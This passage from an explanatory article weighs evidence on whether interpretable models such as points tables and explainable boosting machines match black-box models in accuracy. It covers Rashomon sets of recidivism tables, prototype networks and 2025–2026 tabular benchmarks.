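Singh and Castillo then collected 78 points tables with similar accuracy and similar error rates across demographic groups. Two tables agreed on 91% of people on average. For nearly 70% of people, all 78 tables gave the same prediction. For the rest, the prediction depended at least partly on which table the prison used. Most of these people were close to the cutoff.

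The 78 tables are only a sample of the possible good models, and all had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a person's risk because of a sign of progress in rehabilitation. Singh and Castillo think these conditions may have reduced disagreement, and note that earlier studies often found more of it, including on COMPAS data.

Rudin treats the variety as an advantage. According to INFORMS, she argued in her 2026 keynote that having many good models creates "freedom" to choose one that is simple and agrees with expert knowledge. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues describe software that lets a user browse the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data and pick one that treats groups more fairly. This answers the worry that interpretability or fairness must reduce accuracy. The freedom to choose doesn't help a prisoner whom one table would class as low risk and another as high risk, because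 the institution chooses the table.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 tables assigns. On the 2019 releases, ordinary SLIM tables wrongly flagged 43.0% of the people who stayed out of prison, and this method lowered that to 27.8%. However, it also missed more of the people who returned, 31.1% compared with 17.0%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, at 70.6%, so the choice between the methods depends on which errors a prison system would rather make.

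### Images, language and noise

Rudin's 2018 paper excludes raw pixels and sound from her claim. Her 2025 essay limits it to problems with noisy outcomes. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so labeling photographs is noise-free, and she says this is why extremely complex neural networks dominate vision and language. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues would also allow black boxes where they are 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason for the answer, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

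The 2018 and 2025 boundaries usually give the same result, because photographs tend to have clear labels, while the outcomes predicted from court records tend to be uncertain. They give different results for predicting future breast cancer from a mammogram. The input is raw pixels, so by the 2018 boundary a black box could well be more accurate. But the outcome is noisy, because one woman can develop cancer while another with a nearly identical image does not, so by the 2025 boundary there should be no tradeoff.

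Rudin's theory resolves part of this conflict, because it applies only when the data are noisy and simple models can imitate complex ones. A short list of rules about individual pixels can't imitate a neural network that recognizes tissue. Some network has to turn the pixels into meaningful features first. The theorems don't show whether making the rest of the model readable would then reduce accuracy, which has to be tested by comparing AUCs directly on the same women.

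Prototype networks combine a deep network with steps that a user can follow. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, a paper from Rudin's group, say that deep networks are "far superior" to traditional interpretable models at classifying images. A prototype network therefore uses a deep network first, to turn each part of an image into a list of numbers. The second stage compares those numbers with stored examples, called prototypes, and finds the part of the image that best matches each prototype. The last stage adds up the weighted match scores to choose a class. A user can see, for example, that the network assigned a bird to a species because its wing resembled a stored wing.

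This is a weaker kind of interpretability than a rule list offers. The user can see which image parts the network treats as similar, but the deep first stage still determines the similarity. Donnelly and colleagues note that some matches may not be meaningful. The model can also be large, since the original design used ten prototypes for each of 200 classes.

Donnelly and colleagues found many equally good prototype networks by keeping the first two stages fixed and varying the weights in the last. They tested the method on pictures of birds, cars and dogs with six deep networks. Accuracy held up when they removed up to 100 prototypes, so a user could delete a misleading one without retraining the network. These tests compare prototype networks with one another, so they don't measure how much accuracy the design loses against an ordinary deep network.

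In an interview with Gulan (2026), Rudin said that researchers know how to interpret image models but called natural language processing "the toughest frontier". Her description of language as noise-free is doubtful. It fits a task such as identifying which language a sentence is in, but predicting the next word is very noisy because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Even so, large neural networks are far better at it than simple models, because they learn from so much text that noise no longer prevents a complex model from doing better.

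## Do other researchers' tests on tabular data find a gap?

Several teams with no stake in Rudin's methods published tests in 2025 and 2026. They found that black boxes are more accurate on average, but that their lead is usually tiny or absent on data about loans and patients.

### A gap of 1.7 points

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine) on 13 real datasets. They tuned each one and repeated the test on 20 random splits of the data. On the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the only ones where AUC applies, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model.

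Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between the black boxes and the additive model to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a missed payment might be a worse sign for someone with a short credit history than for someone with a long one. An additive model that doesn't include pairs of features has to subtract the same number of points from both people's scores. They conclude that "the interpretable model does carry a real accuracy cost here" and that their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice but don't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest a decision.

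The result provides little evidence about Rudin's narrower claim. Three of the eight datasets are medical, and the others cover spam, speech sounds, the breakdown of chemicals, and red and white wine. None covers credit or crime. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known German credit dataset because most of its columns are yes-or-no, which made it useless for comparing explanation methods, their main purpose. The 0.917 figure is an average of four black boxes, so someone who picked the best one for each dataset might see a larger gap.

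The same gap can seem small or large depending on how it is expressed. The black boxes' AUC is 1.7 points higher than the additive model's. If error is defined as 1 minus AUC, the black boxes have 17% less error (0.083 compared with 0.100).

Which description is more useful depends on the number of decisions and how serious a mistake is. A payments company that checks millions of transactions for fraud could save a lot of money by removing a sixth of its errors, while a county court with a few hundred cases a year would struggle to detect the difference. AUC averages over every cutoff, but a bank uses only one, so neither figure gives the number of wrong decisions. The bank would need to count the extra defaults and refusals at its own cutoff. For instance, a black box that prevented 200 more defaults a year at $5,000 each would save $1 million, however small the gap in AUC.

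### Explainable boosting machines against boosted trees

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the additive model that did well in the Kentucky tests. Its algorithm works through the features in turn, making many small corrections to each feature's curve. It then selects pairs of features that would reduce the remaining error and gives each pair its own table. The model can therefore include some interactions, and a reader can still plot every part of it.

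*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared EBMs with XGBoost and LightGBM, another version of boosted trees, on 24 real and 16 synthetic datasets. The paper's purpose was to introduce a different interpretable method, so Krishnamoorthy had no obvious reason to favor either side of this comparison. On the real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094, the EBM 0.9080 and XGBoost 0.9079. Across all 40 datasets, neither LightGBM nor XGBoost differed significantly from the EBM.

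The table shows AUCs for the credit, crime and health datasets, then for two datasets with large gaps. RuleFit is a smaller interpretable model that adds up short rules taken from trees.

| Dataset | Rows | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 0.770 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.779 |
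| FICO | 9,871 | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.923 | 0.916 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.855 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 0.843 | 0.796 | 0.781 | 0.798 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.910 | 0.856 |
| Speech sounds | 5,404 | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.961 | 0.934 |

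On the first nine datasets the EBM is never more than 0.2 points behind, and it leads on all four health datasets. This is what Rudin's claim predicts. But the health datasets are small. The hepatitis data have only about 32 patients with the rarer outcome, so the EBM's lead of nearly five points there could be luck. The FICO row is odd because Rudin and her coauthors got about 0.80 with every kind of model on data from FICO's competition. Krishnamoorthy may have used a different version of the data.

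The speech-sound result is also relevant to Selbæk and Hammer's explanation. Krishnamoorthy's EBMs had five pair tables, yet the EBM trailed LightGBM by 3.5 points on this dataset. Either the model needed other pairs, or the useful interactions involve three or more features.

One weakness is that Krishnamoorthy tried only a few settings for each method, including the EBM. XGBoost could have 100 or 200 trees, and the tuning procedure chose 200 about two-thirds of the time, so more trees might have raised its score.

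*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. It included no black boxes, so it can't measure the gap, but it does help with designing tests that could. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, no interpretable method was consistently ahead, so a researcher who tries only one may underestimate how accurate an interpretable model can be.

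### Clinical prediction

In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies comparing logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no difference in AUC on average. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning had an advantage large enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage therefore came from the less reliable comparisons.

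That review supports Rudin's claim, but the typical study in it had little more than a thousand patients, and small samples favor simple models. The review also predates the newest neural networks for tabular data.

In more recent tests on health data, additive models did better than linear ones. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that an EBM scored 0.840 on the diabetes data, against 0.837 for LightGBM and 0.836 for a neural network called RealMLP. For a dataset of complications after heart attacks, it reports log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. The EBM scored 0.445, LightGBM 0.453, the best neural network 0.430 and the linear model 0.589. A hospital that tried only ordinary logistic regression on these data would see a large tradeoff, and most of it would disappear with an additive model.

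### Where the methods stand in late 2026

TabArena is a public benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new models. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, datasets without a real prediction task and datasets generated by a fixed formula. They tested each method with its default settings and up to 200 random ones, and also tested weighted averages of the resulting models. The EBM's designers supplied the range of settings to search, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its results.

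The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. Each dataset is a match between two methods, and a lead of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win about 91% of the time. BeyondArena is a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, including very large ones and some where the model must predict later cases from earlier ones.

Tabular foundation models now lead both. Developers pretrain such a network on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. A user then gives it the labeled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it makes the predictions without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 29 million parameters and includes the leaderboards as of October 2026. The table gives Elo ratings from those leaderboards, using the tuned and averaged version of every method except Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model that runs on its default settings.

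| Method | TabArena, all 51 | TabArena, 38 classification | TabArena, 13 regression | BeyondArena, all 142 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 1,429 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 1,113 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | not listed |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 908 |

Gaps are comparable only within a column, because the two benchmarks set their scales differently. Based on the ratings over all of TabArena, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. LightGBM's expected win rate against the EBM is about 66% for classification (predicting categories) and 89% for regression (predicting numbers). Rudin's evidence is mostly about classification. The EBM's rating slightly overstates how well interpretable models do, because TabArena averages several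 EBMs and a person would want to read only one.

These results rule out any claim that interpretable models match the best black boxes on tabular data in general. They don't show how much less accurate interpretable models are, because Elo measures how often a model wins but not by how much. For instance, XGBoost's small leads on all twelve Kentucky outcomes would produce a very large Elo gap.

The leaderboard does measure the size of the gaps, using "improvability", the percentage of a method's error that the best method on each dataset would remove. For classification, it averages 22% for the EBM, 19% for LightGBM and 6% for Kumo-Tabular. But because improvability is relative, it gives most weight to datasets that are easy to predict. On a survey of airline customers' satisfaction, LightGBM scored 0.995 and the EBM 0.986, so a lead of only 0.009 meant 64% less error. On credit card defaults,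 a neural network called TabM scored 0.788 and the EBM 0.784, which is 2% less error.

The individual datasets in the 2025 results fit Rudin's distinction between noisy and clean outcomes fairly well. On credit card defaults, LightGBM led the EBM by 0.1 points. On the German credit data, LightGBM led by 0.9 points, whereas the EBM led by 1.4 in Krishnamoorthy's test. That dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so gaps of that size depend on the details of the test. The EBM did much worse on physical measurements. Its typical error in predicting airfoil noise was 33% higher than LightGBM's and 80% higher than that of TabPFNv2, an early foundation model.

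But on credit card defaults, a noisy problem, the linear model scored 0.745, almost four points below the EBM. This fits Rudin's view that linear models are often too simple.

Rudin remarked in 2025 that complex neural networks can't make progress on many noisy problems. That was nearly right for credit card defaults, where the best networks in the TabArena paper led the EBM by 0.4 points. It was less accurate for predicting who would buy an insurance policy, where TabPFNv2 scored 0.773 and both the EBM and LightGBM scored 0.761. Her remark needs to be tested again because the foundation models of 2026 rank far above those of 2025. The October leaderboards can't be used for this, because they combine results on loans and patients with results on every other kind of data.

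Cheng and colleagues give a reason to expect a smaller lead on noisy data. When they generate synthetic tables to train TabAbax, they discard those whose outcome is too hard to predict. They warn that many real datasets resemble the discarded tables, so the model may do worse on them. However, this limit comes from one training recipe, which a developer could change.

### Does the analyst's time count?

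In 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that there is a tradeoff once the analyst's labor is counted. A good interpretable model may need weeks of work on features and constraints, while boosted trees give a strong result in an afternoon, so with a fixed budget the interpretable model could be less accurate. Rudin replies that in high-stakes work, the extra labor costs less than a flawed model.

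Her reply is convincing for a score that courts will apply to thousands of people over many years, but weaker for a small clinic that needs a prediction this month and employs no data scientist. By making it, she also concedes part of the objection, because her claim is then about what interpretable models can achieve with enough effort.

Interpretable models can need more computing time, but a few minutes of computing matter little next to weeks of an expert's time. Krishnamoorthy's computer took about 21 seconds to tune an EBM, 8 seconds for XGBoost and 126 seconds for RuleFit. Billa and colleagues found that methods which search for very sparse models take significantly longer to train, and call this an "interpretability tax". Foundation models have made Dietterich's objection stronger since 2018, because the best of them now lead the rankings without any tuning.

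### Do people understand the interpretable models better?

Both sides of the debate also assume that small trees and linear models are easier to understand than random forests and neural networks. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this assumption in 2022, using policy problems from education and housing. They asked participants to predict a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they felt they understood it. Black boxes could be as understandable to participants as interpretable models, possibly because extra information about a model confused people.

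Bell's results affect what a user gains by choosing an interpretable model, not the claim that such models are as accurate. If a loan officer understands an additive model no better than boosted trees, equal accuracy is a poor reason to switch. One reply is that guessing a model's output is only one use of interpretability. An auditor with a points table can recompute a prisoner's score and find a mistyped number of arrests, even if most people would find the table confusing at first. Bell's results therefore count more against calling a model interpretable because of its type than against Rudin's own view that interpretability depends on who will use it.

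### Can the claim be refuted?

If each field defines interpretability for itself, as Rudin holds, her claim is hard to test. A defender can answer any failed test by saying that the researchers chose the wrong kind of interpretable model, and a critic can answer any successful one by saying that the model was never interpretable.

Whether an EBM counts as interpretable depends on the definition. On the real datasets, Krishnamoorthy's EBMs averaged 2,278 table cells and the XGBoost models averaged 1,674 leaves, so the EBMs were more complicated by that count. But an EBM's cells form one curve per feature and a few tables for pairs of features, which a person can look at one at a time, while XGBoost's leaves belong to a hundred or more overlapping trees. RuleFit averaged only 133 terms, and it trailed LightGBM by 0.9 points.

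A researcher can make the claim testable by defining three things before seeing the results: the largest model that counts as interpretable, the largest gap that counts as "similar", and the kind of data. RuleFit's average on Krishnamoorthy's real datasets would just pass with a limit of 150 terms and a margin of one point, but would fail if the margin were half a point. The EBM would pass with either margin, but only if the size limit allowed thousands of cells.

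The condition that outcomes be noisy also needs care. If "noisy" just means that no black box has done much better yet, the claim is true by definition. A fairer test would choose the types of outcome in advance, such as loan default or hospital readmission, and count every dataset with those outcomes, including those where a black box is more accurate.
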